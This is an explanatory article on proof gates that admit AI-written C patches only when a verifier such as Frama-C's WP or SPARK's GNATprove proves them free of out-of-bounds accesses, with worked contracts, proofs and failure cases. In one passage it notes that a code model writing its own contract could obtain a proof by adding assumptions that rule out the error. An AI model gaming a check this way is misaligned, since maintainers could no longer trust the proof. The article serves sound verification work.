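# Proofs of buffer safety as a gate on AI-written C patches: what they certify and what they miss

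## Out-of-bounds errors in C and the idea of a proof gate

People still use C, a programming language from the early 1970s, to write operating systems, web servers and many of the small libraries that other software depends on. C programs keep much of their data in arrays, but the language does not check that reads and writes stay inside them. An out-of-bounds access is a read or write outside the array the programmer meant to use. It is one of the oldest kinds of security flaw and still one of the most common. Language models now find many of these flaws and write repairs faster than people can check them. One proposed remedy is a proof gate, which means that a project accepts a machine-written repair only if a separate program, called a verifier, proves that the repaired code stays in bounds.

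### Arrays, pointers and what lies next to them

An array is a set of values of one type, stored side by side in memory. Every byte of memory has a number, its address. Suppose an array of ten integers, four bytes each, starts at address 1000. Element 0 fills bytes 1000 to 1003, and element 9, the last, ends at byte 1039. To find an element, the program multiplies its position by four and adds 1000. The same calculation for element 10, which does not exist, gives 1040, the address of a byte that belongs to something else.

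When one C function hands an array to another, it passes only a pointer, a variable holding the address of the first element. The pointer's type gives the size of each element, but the pointer doesn't include the number of elements. Programmers therefore pass the length separately, and C doesn't enforce that it matches the array. A caller can pass a pointer to 32 bytes along with a length of 64, and the compiler will usually accept it. Java and Python store the length with the array and check every access while the program runs. C leaves the check to the programmer, which is part of why it is fast.

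The C standard classes an out-of-bounds access as undefined behaviour, which means it sets no rule for what the program does next. Sometimes the address lies outside the program's own memory and the operating system stops the program. Often, though, the neighbouring bytes belong to the same program, so the access succeeds and nobody notices. Compilers may also optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens, so the same bad access can have different effects in different builds of a program.

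An attacker can use a read past the end of a buffer to steal data. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014. A client could send a few bytes, claim to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and ask for them back. The server copied the claimed amount into its reply, including whatever lay next to the message in memory, which was sometimes passwords and private keys.

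A write past the end of an array is usually worse than a read. C programs keep a function's local arrays on the stack, which also holds the return address, where the processor continues once the function ends. An attacker who sends more bytes than the array holds can overwrite that address and choose what runs next. Compilers and operating systems now make this harder with defenses such as a secret value beside the return address and a random memory layout. Attackers often bypass these defenses by using an out-of-bounds read to leak the secret or the layout. In 2026, a stack overflow of this kind in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, let an attacker on the network run code without logging in.

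The FreeBSD flaw appears on a dashboard where the AI company Anthropic lists vulnerabilities that its Claude models found in open-source software. In November 2026, the dashboard had 95 public records with CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Of these, 50 were out-of-bounds accesses, 45 of them writes. The list depends on where Anthropic pointed its models and which cases are old enough to publish, so it isn't a representative sample of software flaws, but it shows how small the mistakes can be. In NSS, Mozilla's encryption library, an array had room for 22 protocol extensions and there were 23. In the office suite LibreOffice, a check compared a position with double the size of the array. In the mail server Exim, a read one position too far was enough to let an attacker run code, so reads are not always less serious than writes.

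### More findings and fixes than people can check

Programmers fix such a flaw with a patch, a set of changes to the source code that is often just a few lines long. In an open-source project, anyone may propose one. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, read it, test it and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

Code models, the language models that people use to write or change programs, have disrupted this arrangement by finding more flaws than maintainers can handle and by writing patches at almost no cost. In May 2026 Anthropic described the first weeks of a programme in which about fifty partner organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that progress used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and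 patch them. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight findings.

Those numbers come from a company that sells the models, so they should be read with some care. The security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem". The dashboard lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can compare with the details once Anthropic publishes them. This rules out later tampering but cannot show that a finding is real. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94 percent, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers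 without that check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. Patches also lag behind reports by weeks or months, so the one-in-eight figure will probably rise.

Maintainers, who are not selling AI models, report much the same thing. The data-transfer tool curl, which has many billions of installations, received 181 reports of bugs or vulnerabilities in 2025, about as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, maintains the code with six other volunteers. At first many AI reports were nonsense, describing invented functions and crashes. By the spring of 2026 most were good, but Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, expected the "avalanche" to make the overload worse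 and noted that attackers could run the same tools before projects caught up. Li and Song, in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), recount that AI-generated reports to the Linux kernel rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within about two years, and that enough of them were correct that the kernel needed more maintainers. In a Linux Foundation survey that Zorz described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

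One response is to have people filter the findings first. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Wolf and Cochran argue that maintainers need fixes, and models can supply them, at least in quantity. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous fifteen months combined. Anthropic's business customers used another model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

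Writing a patch with AI is now cheap. In the tests behind 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), an attempt cost $2.11 with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Those costs don't include confirming that a patch fixes the vulnerability and changes nothing else. 1Password calls a generated patch "a candidate, not proof". Someone has to check it, because only about a quarter of the patches in the tests met both conditions.

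A proof gate on patches would not clear the whole backlog. At curl, the slow part is understanding each report, which takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. A gate would do little to speed up the handling of reports, except that maintainers could set aside a report of an overrun in code that a verifier has already proved safe, unless the report points to a false assumption behind the proof. It could save a lot of labour in reviewing machine-written patches, which arrive in whatever numbers someone is willing to pay for.

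### Running a program and reasoning about it

Projects already check patches by machine, mostly with tests. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In fuzzing, a tool runs the program on generated inputs, often millions of them, and watches for a crash. Many out-of-bounds accesses cause no crash, so developers combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, which is code the compiler adds to stop the program when a memory error occurs.

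These methods find many bugs, but they cover only the inputs tried. A function that takes two ordinary 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost six centuries. Tests can also miss bugs that appear only after a particular sequence of calls. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small library that returns a stream of data in chunks. Its read function should never copy more than what remains of the stream, but it compares the request with the stream's total size. The first read is always safe. If a client then asks a 64-byte stream for 40 bytes twice, the second call copies the 24 bytes that are left and 16 more from beyond the end. The fuzzing program in the example reads only once before closing the stream, so it can never trigger the bug.

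A proof is built from the program's text, without running it, and covers all inputs at once, but it holds only if its assumptions do. Frama-C, a set of open-source analysis tools for C, includes one tool that checks conditions while the program runs and guarantees only the run it monitors. Others analyse the source code and aim at guarantees for every possible run.

### Contracts, verifiers and solvers

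Code can only be proved correct against an exact statement, and for a single function that statement is its contract. For example, a customer hands an oil shop a bottle labelled with its volume, and the clerk pours the amount on the label without measuring the bottle. The customer must meet the precondition, which is that the bottle holds at least as much as the label states. The shop must meet the postcondition, which is that the bottle comes back with the stated amount in it. The contract also limits what the clerk may touch, so no oil may end up on the counter. If a customer puts a one-litre label on a half-litre bottle and the oil runs over, the customer has broken the contract, not the shop.

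A C function that fills an array typically receives a pointer to the array and a separate length. The function has no way to check the array's actual size, so its precondition has to state that the array is at least as long as the given length.

A deductive verifier takes code together with its contracts and works out what must be true for the code to satisfy them on every input the preconditions allow. It examines the code without running it, and checks whether any allowed input could cause a buffer overflow. Wherever one function calls another, the verifier checks that the caller has met the called function's precondition, and the caller may then rely on that function's postcondition. This lets the verifier treat each function separately, which keeps large programs manageable.

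The result is a list of logical formulas, often a long one. The verifier passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for statements about numbers, arrays and similar data. Frama-C's developers report that solvers prove up to 98 percent of such formulas automatically in real-world case studies. That figure is a best case, and it comes after a person has written the contracts and further hints for the proof. When a proof fails, the code may be wrong, but Li and Song point out that the specification may instead lack an assumption or a guarantee that the proof needs. The solver can also run out of time. A gate of this kind will therefore reject some good patches.

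### The proposal

A proof gate puts these tools between the code model and the project. People review and approve a function's contract, and after that a patch may not change it. The model submits a patch, and the verifier tries to prove it against the approved contract. If the verifier proves every formula, the project can merge the patch. Otherwise the model tries again, or a person takes over. Reviewers read one contract, which can serve for many patches.

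Kleppmann had already argued for the broader idea in *Prediction* (2025). He wrote that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and that it does not matter if the model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration that started from the view that the standard defences no longer suffice and produced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A proof rules out only the faults that its statement covers, and a gate for out-of-bounds accesses covers one kind of fault, though a common and dangerous one. Galois, a company that works on such proofs and so has an interest in them, therefore overstates the case when it calls the process of proving a system correct "the last patch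 you need".

Whether the gate is worth having depends partly on what the proof establishes about the patch. A patch that makes a function reject every input stays in bounds, so the verifier will pass it unless the contract requires more than buffer safety.

A proof gate also depends on who checks the contract. In the example from Lim and colleagues, a prover can validly show that a program that reads once and stops never crashes, even though the library still reads past the end of its data for anyone who calls it twice. They conclude that the hard part of verification is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. If the model that writes the patch also writes the contract, it can get its proof by adding assumptions that rule out the error. If people write the contract, their time is the limit again, though the contract is usually shorter than the code and changes less often.

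## How a deductive verifier proves that an array access is in bounds

A short C function, `read_payload`, is enough to show such a proof from start to finish. It takes a network packet whose first byte gives the length of the message that follows, copies the message into a second array, and returns that length.

```c
int read_payload(const unsigned char *pkt, int len,
                 unsigned char *out, int cap)
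{
  int n = pkt[0];
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = pkt[i + 1];
  return n;
}
```

The argument `pkt` points to the packet, and `len` is the number of bytes that arrived. `out` points to a destination with room for `cap` bytes. The sender chooses `n`, and the function never compares it with `len` or `cap`. If a packet of 4 bytes starts with the value 200, the loop reads `pkt[1]` to `pkt[200]`. Only the first three of those bytes belong to the packet, so the function reads 197 bytes past its end, the same kind of over-read as Heartbleed on a smaller scale.

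A correct patch adds one line after the line that sets `n`:

```c
  if (n > len - 1 || n > cap) return -1;
```

The packet's length field takes up one byte, which leaves `len - 1` bytes for the message. The patched function returns -1 if the value in that field is greater than `len - 1` or more than the destination can hold.

### The contract

Programmers write contracts for Frama-C in ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language. They put them in comments that start with `/*@`, which compilers skip. A contract for `read_payload` that covers its use of memory looks like this:

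```c
/*@ requires len >= 1 && cap >= 0;
    requires \valid_read(pkt + (0 .. len-1));
    requires \valid(out + (0 .. cap-1));
    requires \separated(pkt + (0 .. len-1), out + (0 .. cap-1));
    assigns out[0 .. cap-1];
*/
```

The `requires` lines form the precondition. The expression `pkt + (0 .. len-1)` stands for the pointers from `pkt` to `pkt + len - 1`. So the program must be able to read `len` bytes starting at `pkt` and write `cap` bytes starting at `out`, and the two ranges must not overlap. The `assigns` line lists the memory that the function may change, apart from its local variables.

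The condition `len >= 1` is needed because the range is empty when `len` is 0, and *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language* (Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty set of pointers as valid. Without the condition, a `len` of 0 would make the second line hold for any pointer, and the function would read `pkt[0]` from an empty packet.

This contract has no postcondition, which would start with `ensures`, so it does not specify what the function returns or which bytes it copies.

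### What `\valid` means

ACSL divides a program's memory into blocks. Each declared variable or array is one block, and so is each piece of memory that the program gets from `malloc`, C's allocation function. A block has a base address and a length in bytes, and a pointer's offset is its distance from the base. In the ACSL reference, Baudin and colleagues give two conditions for `\valid_read(p)`:

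```
\offset(p) >= 0
\offset(p) + sizeof(*p) <= \block_length(p)
```

`sizeof(*p)` is the size of the value that `p` points to, so the whole value has to fit in the block. In a block of 4 bytes, a pointer to a single byte is valid at offset 3, because 3 + 1 is 4, but invalid at offset 4. A pointer to a four-byte integer is valid only at offset 0. The stronger condition `\valid(p)` also requires that the program may write there. Pointers to text constants, for example, can meet only the weaker condition, because a C program may read text constants but not change them.

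Other tools check nearly the same inequality while the program runs. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool as a source of emergency fixes. A language model finds the pointer behind a crash and the start and end of its buffer. The tool then inserts a check that runs each time the program reaches the access, and stops the program if the pointer lies before the start or the value it points to runs past the end. A verifier has to prove in advance that the access will stay within the buffer every time, so the program needs no extra check.

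### Weakest preconditions

The proving in this example is the job of a Frama-C plug-in called WP, short for "weakest precondition". Its method goes back to Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra in the late 1960s. The basic notation is the Hoare triple:

```
{P} S {Q}
```

The Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the statement S runs, Q is true afterwards. Usually many different P work. For example, `x > 0` holds after `x = x + 1` if x was above 100 before, but also if x was at least 0. The weakest precondition, written wp(S, Q), is the least demanding condition that works.

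The WP plug-in starts from a property that should hold at some point in a function and works backwards, statement by statement, to the function's first line (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026, *WP Plug-in Manual*). The result is a condition W on the function's inputs. The proof obligation is then P ⇒ W, which means that the contract's precondition P is at least as strong as W.

For an assignment, the backward step is a substitution:

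```
wp(x = e, Q)  =  Q with e in place of x
```

For the assignment `x = x + 1` and the goal `x > 0`, the verifier derives the condition `x + 1 > 0`. Here `x` is the old value, so `x + 1` is the new value, which must be positive.

A branch splits the formula in two:

```
wp(if (c) A else B, Q)  =  (c ⇒ wp(A, Q)) and (not c ⇒ wp(B, Q))
```

The patch to `read_payload` is a branch of this kind. If its condition is true, the function returns -1 before the loop, so there are no array accesses to prove safe. If the condition is false, the verifier can assume `n <= len - 1` and `n <= cap` in everything that follows. The patch helps the proof only by supplying these two facts.

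Applied literally, the rule copies the formula for the rest of the function into both halves, so twenty branches in a row would produce about a million copies. WP avoids this by giving variables new names in each branch and joining them afterwards, which keeps the formula's size roughly proportional to the length of the program.

Loops need more help, because the verifier can't know how many times a loop will run and so can't step back through it one pass at a time. The programmer, or a code model, has to supply a loop invariant. For `read_payload` the annotations go directly above the `for` line:

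```c
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
      loop assigns i, out[0 .. n-1];
      loop variant n - i;
  */
```

WP turns the invariant into two obligations. First, the invariant must hold when the loop starts. At that point `i` is 0, and `n` can't be negative because it comes from an unsigned byte, so `0 <= 0 <= n` is true. Second, each pass must preserve the invariant. A pass ends with `i++`, so by the substitution rule the verifier must show that `0 <= i + 1 <= n` holds before that step. This follows from `0 <= i` and from `i < n`, the condition for entering the pass. By induction, the invariant holds however many times the loop runs.

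Inside the loop and after it, the verifier discards what it had derived about the variables listed under `loop assigns` and keeps only the invariant. `n`, `len` and `cap` are not listed, so the verifier can still use the two facts from the patch. A missing invariant can make an obvious property unprovable. *A Lesson on Verification of IoT Software with Frama-C*, a tutorial by Blanchard, Kosmatov and Loulergue, gives the example of a loop that sets every element of an array to zero. To prove that the array ends up all zeros, the verifier needs an invariant that limits the loop counter and a second one stating that the elements before position `i` are already zero.

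The last annotation, the loop variant, is a number that must shrink on every pass without becoming negative, which shows that the loop ends. The bounds proof doesn't depend on it, but Frama-C by default also requires a proof that each function terminates.

### The two bounds obligations

By default, WP does not check array bounds. Its manual gives the example of a function that swaps two integers through pointers, with a contract that does not require the pointers to be valid. WP reports four of four goals proved, along with the warning "Missing RTE guards". The option `-wp-rte` turns on the RTE (run-time error) plug-in, which generates the missing conditions.

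The `-wp-rte` option is essential for a proof gate. Suppose a half-finished patch to `read_payload` checks `n > cap` but doesn't check `len`. The patch satisfies the contract's `assigns` line, which restricts writes to `out[0 .. cap-1]`. Without `-wp-rte`, WP generates no obligation for the reads, so it could prove every goal for a function that still leaks 197 bytes. People therefore have to set both the contract and the verifier's settings, and a patch must not be able to change either.

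With the option on, the RTE plug-in inserts an assertion before every operation that could go wrong. Herrmann, Signoles and Blanchard (2026), in *RTE Runtime Error Annotation Generation*, list the forms these take. When the code indexes an array of known size, such as ten elements, the assertions are simply `0 <= i` and `i < 10`. `read_payload` has only pointers, so the assertions use validity instead:

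```c
  /*@ assert rte: mem_access: \valid_read(pkt + 0); */
  int n = pkt[0];
  ...
    /*@ assert rte: mem_access: \valid(out + i); */
    /*@ assert rte: mem_access: \valid_read(pkt + (i + 1)); */
    out[i] = pkt[i + 1];
```

The plug-in also adds assertions that `len - 1` and `i + 1` don't overflow, since an overflowing calculation could produce a wrong index. The assertion about `pkt[0]` follows at once from `len >= 1`. The two inside the loop take a little more work. At that point, the verifier has these facts:

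1. The program can read `pkt[k]` for every k from 0 to `len - 1` (contract).
2. The program can write `out[k]` for every k from 0 to `cap - 1` (contract).
3. `n <= len - 1` (patch).
4. `n <= cap` (patch).
5. `0 <= i` (loop invariant).
6. `i < n` (loop condition).

The first two remain true during the loop because the loop frees no memory, and the proof assumes that no other thread does either.

For the read, the verifier must prove `0 <= i + 1 <= len - 1`. Fact 5 gives `i + 1 >= 1`, which proves the lower bound. Because `i` and `n` are integers, `i < n` implies `i + 1 <= n`, and `n <= len - 1` by fact 3, which proves the upper bound. The index is therefore in the range that fact 1 covers.

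For the write, the verifier must prove `0 <= i <= cap - 1`. Fact 5 gives the lower bound. Facts 6 and 4 give `i < n <= cap`, so `i` is at most `cap - 1`, and the write is in bounds by fact 2.

An SMT solver usually proves the obligation by contradiction. It takes the six facts, adds the claim that the index is out of range, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. If it can show that no such numbers exist, it has proved the obligation. Without the patch, facts 3 and 4 are missing and neither goal follows.

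Now suppose a code model proposes a slightly different line:

```c
  if (n > len || n > cap) return -1;
```

Fact 3 becomes `n <= len`. The same steps now give `i + 1 <= n <= len`, which allows `i + 1` to be one more than the goal permits, and the function can in fact read out of bounds. If a 4-byte packet has a first byte of 4 and the destination has room for at least 4, neither comparison is true, so the loop starts. On its last pass, `i` is 3 and the function reads `pkt[4]`, one byte past the end of the packet.

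This patch handles ordinary packets correctly and returns -1 for the original attack with the value 200, so it would pass a test suite built from valid traffic and the reported exploit. A fuzzer with a sanitizer would probably find the error soon, because a random first byte triggers it one time in 256. In larger programs, the inputs that trigger such an error can be much rarer, but the proof would fail for the same reason.

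### What an unproved obligation means

Frama-C doesn't report the off-by-one patch as wrong. For each obligation, WP passes on the solver's verdict, which can be "valid", "unknown", "timeout" or "stepout". "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without an answer. "Timeout" means that it ran out of time, by default after two seconds, and "stepout" means that it used up a fixed number of steps. None of these verdicts means that the obligation is false, let alone that the program has a bug.

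Deleting the loop invariant from the correct patch makes the proof fail, although the function is as safe as before. Without the invariant, the formula lacks fact 5 and requires only that `i` be an integer below `n`. That allows `i` to be -5, and a write to `out[-5]` would be out of bounds. The solver therefore can't prove the obligation, even though `i` is never negative in any run, because it starts at 0 and only increases. A proof of safe code can also fail because it involves arithmetic that the solver handles badly.

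WP can ask some solvers for a counterexample, a set of values that would make the obligation false. For the off-by-one patch, these could be `len = 4`, `n = 4` and `i = 3`. For the missing invariant, they could include `i = -5`. Baudin and colleagues caution in the WP manual that such values might not be sufficient to make the obligation false, so they need to be checked. For the off-by-one patch, a person or a code model can build a packet that starts with 4 and run the function with a sanitizer, which will stop it. No packet can produce `i = -5`, so in that case the annotations need the repair.

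Frama-C's tools produce such doubtful cases by design. Correnson, Cuoq and colleagues (2025) write in *Frama-C User Manual* that the platform aims to warn about every place in the code where a run-time error can happen, so it also warns about some code that is fine. Another plug-in, Eva, tracks the possible values of each variable through a whole program and needs no loop invariants. Blanchard and colleagues run it on a program in which x and y are either 0 and 5 or 5 and 0, so their sum is always 5. Eva merges the two cases, computes that each variable is 0 or 5, and warns that a division by the sum might be a division by zero. An option that keeps the cases apart removes the warning but slows the analysis.

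A gate should reject a patch with an unproved obligation, since nobody has shown that the patch is safe. But the same result should not be sent to maintainers as a vulnerability report without an input that triggers the error. The limit on a proof attempt should be set in steps rather than seconds. A proof that takes 1.9 seconds on an idle machine can time out on a busy one, so the gate's result for the same patch could vary with machine load.

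### One function at a time

The proof of `read_payload` takes the precondition for granted. The caller owes it, and WP creates a separate obligation for it at every call. Take this caller:

```c
  unsigned char pkt[64], out[32];
  int got = receive(pkt, 64);
  int n = read_payload(pkt, got, out, 32);
```

Suppose the contract of `receive` guarantees a result between -1 and 64, where -1 signals an error. The verifier can show that `out` has 32 writable bytes and that the two arrays don't overlap, but it can't show `got >= 1`, because `receive` may return -1 or 0. This failure reflects a real bug, since the caller doesn't handle errors. Adding a check for `got < 1` before the call lets the verifier prove the obligation. If the caller passed 64 rather than 32 as the last argument, the obligation for `\valid(out + (0 .. cap-1))` would fail instead.

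WP uses only the contract of a called function, so a vague contract limits what it can prove about the caller. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, a function returns the larger of two numbers, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as both. The function is correct, but WP can't prove that it returns 4 for the inputs 4 and 2, because 5 would also satisfy the postcondition. The contract also has no `assigns` line, so WP must allow for the function changing any variable in the program, and can't prove that an unrelated one kept its value. Similarly, a caller that uses the result of `read_payload` as an index into `out` would need another line in the contract, such as `ensures -1 <= \result <= cap`.

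The separation suits a gate on patches because most patches change the body of only one or two functions. If the contracts of those functions stay the same, every proof about their callers stays valid, and the verifier only has to re-verify the changed functions. WP can also reuse stored solver results for obligations that haven't changed.

If any caller of `read_payload` is unverified, the proof shows only that the function is safe when callers meet its precondition. Even the unpatched function can pass verification if the approved contract has an unrealistic precondition.

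### Casts and aliasing

The substitution rule for assignments works as long as each variable has its own place in memory. Pointers break this assumption. If `p` holds the address of `x`, then `x = x + 1` also changes `*p`, the value that `p` points to, even though `p` doesn't appear in the statement. Two names for the same memory are called aliases, and a verifier that doesn't account for them can prove something false.

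`read_payload` copies `pkt[0]` into the local variable `n`, and no pointer to `n` exists, so the writes to `out` can't change it. The bounds proof didn't use the `\separated` line. But suppose a patch keeps the correct check and rewrites the loop condition as `i < pkt[0]`, and a caller passes the same four-byte array, containing 3, 200, 0 and 0, as both `pkt` and `out`. The check passes because 3 is within both limits. The first iteration then copies 200 into position 0, and the loop runs past the end of the array. The `\separated` line rules out this call, and the proof of the rewritten loop would depend on it.

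WP handles aliases with a memory model, a way of representing memory in formulas, and users can choose between several. The simplest, the Hoare model, gives each C variable one mathematical variable and can't represent access through pointers. The default, Typed, represents memory as separate arrays for integers, floating-point numbers and pointers, and an address as a pair of a block and an offset within it. Even with Typed selected, WP by default uses the Hoare model for variables whose address the program never takes, such as `n` and `i`.

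Typed works only if the program reads data as the same type that it wrote. C programmers often break that rule with a cast, which tells the compiler to treat a pointer as if it had another type. If packets had a two-byte length field, many would read it like this:

```c
  int n = *(uint16_t *)pkt;
```

This line uses a cast to read two of the packet's bytes as one 16-bit number. Correnson (2020), in *WP and incompatible casts*, told a user that WP can't normally prove such code. Writing `pkt[0] * 256 + pkt[1]` avoids the problem because it reads one byte at a time. It also gives the same result on every machine, while the cast's result depends on the processor's byte order. So the gate may reject a code model's sound patch because of how the patch reads a number.

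Since then the developers have added an experimental model, Bytes, which represents memory as individual bytes and supports some of these casts. It assumes that the processor stores the least significant byte first, and its formulas are much harder to prove. Another experimental model, Region, is meant to apply Bytes only where the code mixes types, but its analysis doesn't handle function calls yet.

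`Typed+cast`, a variant of the default memory model, accepts all pointer casts, but the WP manual labels it unsound, meaning it can lead to proofs of false statements. Its formulas may not reflect that a write through one pointer changed a value the program later reads through another. The proof could then rely on a limit on `n` that no longer holds in the program. Correnson mentions conditions under which the variant is safe, but people have to check them by hand. The choice of memory model, like `-wp-rte`, should therefore be a setting that the patch's author can't change.

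Even the sound models make some assumptions about aliases. WP lists these in a warning, and callers are supposed to satisfy them, but WP verifies them only with an experimental option. For functions that store or return pointers, WP also relies on a contract clause describing where those pointers come from, and it does not check whether that clause is correct.

### Valid memory that is the wrong memory

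The definition of `\valid` concerns blocks, and a block can be larger than the array the programmer had in mind. A C struct, for example, groups several variables into one object:

```c
struct session {
  unsigned char name[16];
  unsigned char is_admin;
};
```

Suppose a program has a variable `s` of this type and copies a name from a packet into it. By mistake, the programmer gives the size of the whole struct as the capacity:

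```c
  read_payload(pkt, len, s.name, sizeof s);
```

The struct has 17 bytes, so `cap` is 17. All 17 bytes lie in the same block, so `\valid(out + (0 .. 16))` is true by the ACSL definition. The precondition holds, so the proof of `read_payload` applies. But a packet with a 17-byte message still overwrites `is_admin` with a value the sender chose.

Frama-C catches the direct form of this error. If the code writes `s.name[i]`, the RTE plug-in by default requires `i < 16`, even though more of the struct follows. Herrmann and colleagues note that this is stricter than the C standard. But the rule applies only where the array's name appears in the access. Inside `read_payload` the access is `out[i]`, and nothing there shows that `out` came from a 16-byte field. People could make the rule apply by writing a contract for a function that takes the whole struct and fills in the name, so that the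 access itself mentions the field.

The second difficult case is an access to a valid buffer that isn't the intended one. WP can handle some of these. Suppose an array `b` starts 1,000 bytes after the start of a smaller array `a`. Then `a[1000]` has the same address as `b[0]`, which is valid memory. But WP's default model represents this address as the block of `a` with offset 1000, which is beyond the end of `a`, so the access counts as invalid. A running program has only the address, so E-ACSL, the plug-in that checks annotations at run time, also needs the original pointer. In Frama-C's source code, E-ACSL accepts `\valid(p+i)` only if `p` and `p+i` belong to the same block.

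Checks of this kind don't help when a caller passes the wrong pointer. If it passes a pointer to a 32-byte encryption key instead of the packet, all the preconditions still hold, and the function copies part of the key into the reply.

A wrong length can do similar damage within a single block. Servers often receive every packet into the same large buffer, say of 2,048 bytes. If only 4 bytes arrive but the caller passes 2,048 as `len`, the precondition is still true, because the buffer has 2,048 readable bytes. If the packet starts with 200 and the destination is big enough, the patched and proved function then copies 3 bytes of the packet and 197 bytes left over from earlier ones. The original bug copied from the same 197 positions. To rule this out, the contract must tie `len` to the number of bytes received. ACSL can express this with a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof.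 The receiving function would record the number in it, and `read_payload` would require `len` to be no larger.

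## SPARK, a language whose arrays carry their bounds

Most of the C contract for `read_payload` states how long two arrays are, because a C pointer doesn't record the length of the array it points to. In Ada, which the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s, every array has a first and a last index that the program can look up while it runs. SPARK is a subset of Ada designed for proof, and engineers have used it for train control, air traffic management and spacecraft. Its verifier, GNATprove, from the company AdaCore, works much like the WP plug-in for C.

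For an array `A`, `A'First` and `A'Last` are its bounds, `A'Length` is its length, and `A'Range` is the span from first to last. Contracts can use these expressions directly. In IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), a procedure that overwrites one character of a string `S` has the precondition `Index in S'Range` and takes no separate argument for the length.

### `read_payload` in SPARK

Here is the function with the correct patch already in it:

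```ada
type Byte is mod 256;
type Byte_Array is array (Positive range <>) of Byte;
subtype Result is Integer range -1 .. 255;

procedure Read_Payload (Pkt : in     Byte_Array;
                        Dst : in out Byte_Array;
                        N   :    out Result)
  with Pre => Pkt'Length >= 1
is
begin
   N := Result (Pkt (Pkt'First));
   if N > Pkt'Length - 1 or N > Dst'Length then
      N := -1;
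      return;
   end if;
   for I in 0 .. N - 1 loop
      Dst (Dst'First + I) := Pkt (Pkt'First + 1 + I);
   end loop;
end Read_Payload;
```

`Positive range <>` means that each array of this type has its own bounds, which are positive integers. The destination is now `Dst`, because `out` is a reserved word in Ada, and the result comes back through the parameter `N`.

The precondition is now one line. The two `\valid` lines are unnecessary because an Ada array parameter always refers to a real array with known bounds. The modes `in`, `in out` and `out` partly replace the `assigns` line, since the procedure can't write to an `in` parameter. SPARK's rules replace the `\separated` line by forbidding a call that passes the same variable as both `Pkt` and `Dst`.

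GNATprove creates a formula for every check that Ada would otherwise make at run time, as AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains. In `Read_Payload` these are:

- **Index checks** on `Pkt (Pkt'First)`, on `Dst (Dst'First + I)` and on `Pkt (Pkt'First + 1 + I)`. Each index must lie in the range of its array.
- **Range checks** on the values stored in `N`, which must lie between -1 and 255. A byte is between 0 and 255, so this is trivially true.
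- **Overflow checks** on the additions and subtractions, such as `Dst'First + I`, whose results must fit in an `Integer`.

The precondition proves the first index check, because an array with at least one element has a valid first index. The two index checks in the loop follow from the patch by the same arithmetic as in C. But nobody has to write a loop invariant for them, because Ada guarantees that `I` stays between 0 and `N - 1` and that an array's bounds don't change.

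The off-by-one patch compares `N` with `Pkt'Length` instead of `Pkt'Length - 1`, so GNATprove can't prove the last index check and reports that the check might fail.

Even without a proof, Ada raises an exception before the program can access an index outside the array, as AdaCore's *Enhancing Verification with SPARK and Ada* describes. The unpatched function would therefore not leak 197 bytes, though an attacker could still use it to crash a server. These run-time checks usually add around 10 percent to a program's running time, and AdaCore recommends proof partly as a safe way to compile without them. A project with a proof gate may prefer to keep them anyway, because then a false assumption behind a proof leads to a crash rather than a leak.

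### Why a caller can't pass the wrong `cap`

In the C version, a caller could pass a 32-byte destination with a `cap` of 64. A SPARK caller can't make this mistake because `Read_Payload` has no `cap` parameter. SPARK also prevents the error with the `session` struct, where a programmer passed the 16-byte field `name` with the size of the whole struct. In SPARK, the caller passes `S.Name`, which carries its own bounds.

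The number of bytes received still varies from packet to packet. A caller can account for this by passing a slice, which is part of an array with its own bounds:

```ada
Read_Payload (Pkt (1 .. Got), Dst, N);
```

GNATprove checks that a non-empty slice lies inside `Pkt`, so a `Got` of 65 for an array of 64 bytes would fail. If `Got` is 0 or -1, the slice is empty and the precondition fails, which exposes the same missing error check that WP found in the C caller.

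However, the array can be longer than the message in it, and the bounds only describe the array. If a server reuses one large buffer for every packet and passes the whole buffer instead of a slice, all the checks hold, but the function can still copy bytes left over from earlier packets, as in C. SPARK makes it easy to pass only the slice that holds the message, but a buffer-safety proof doesn't require this.

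### From stone to platinum

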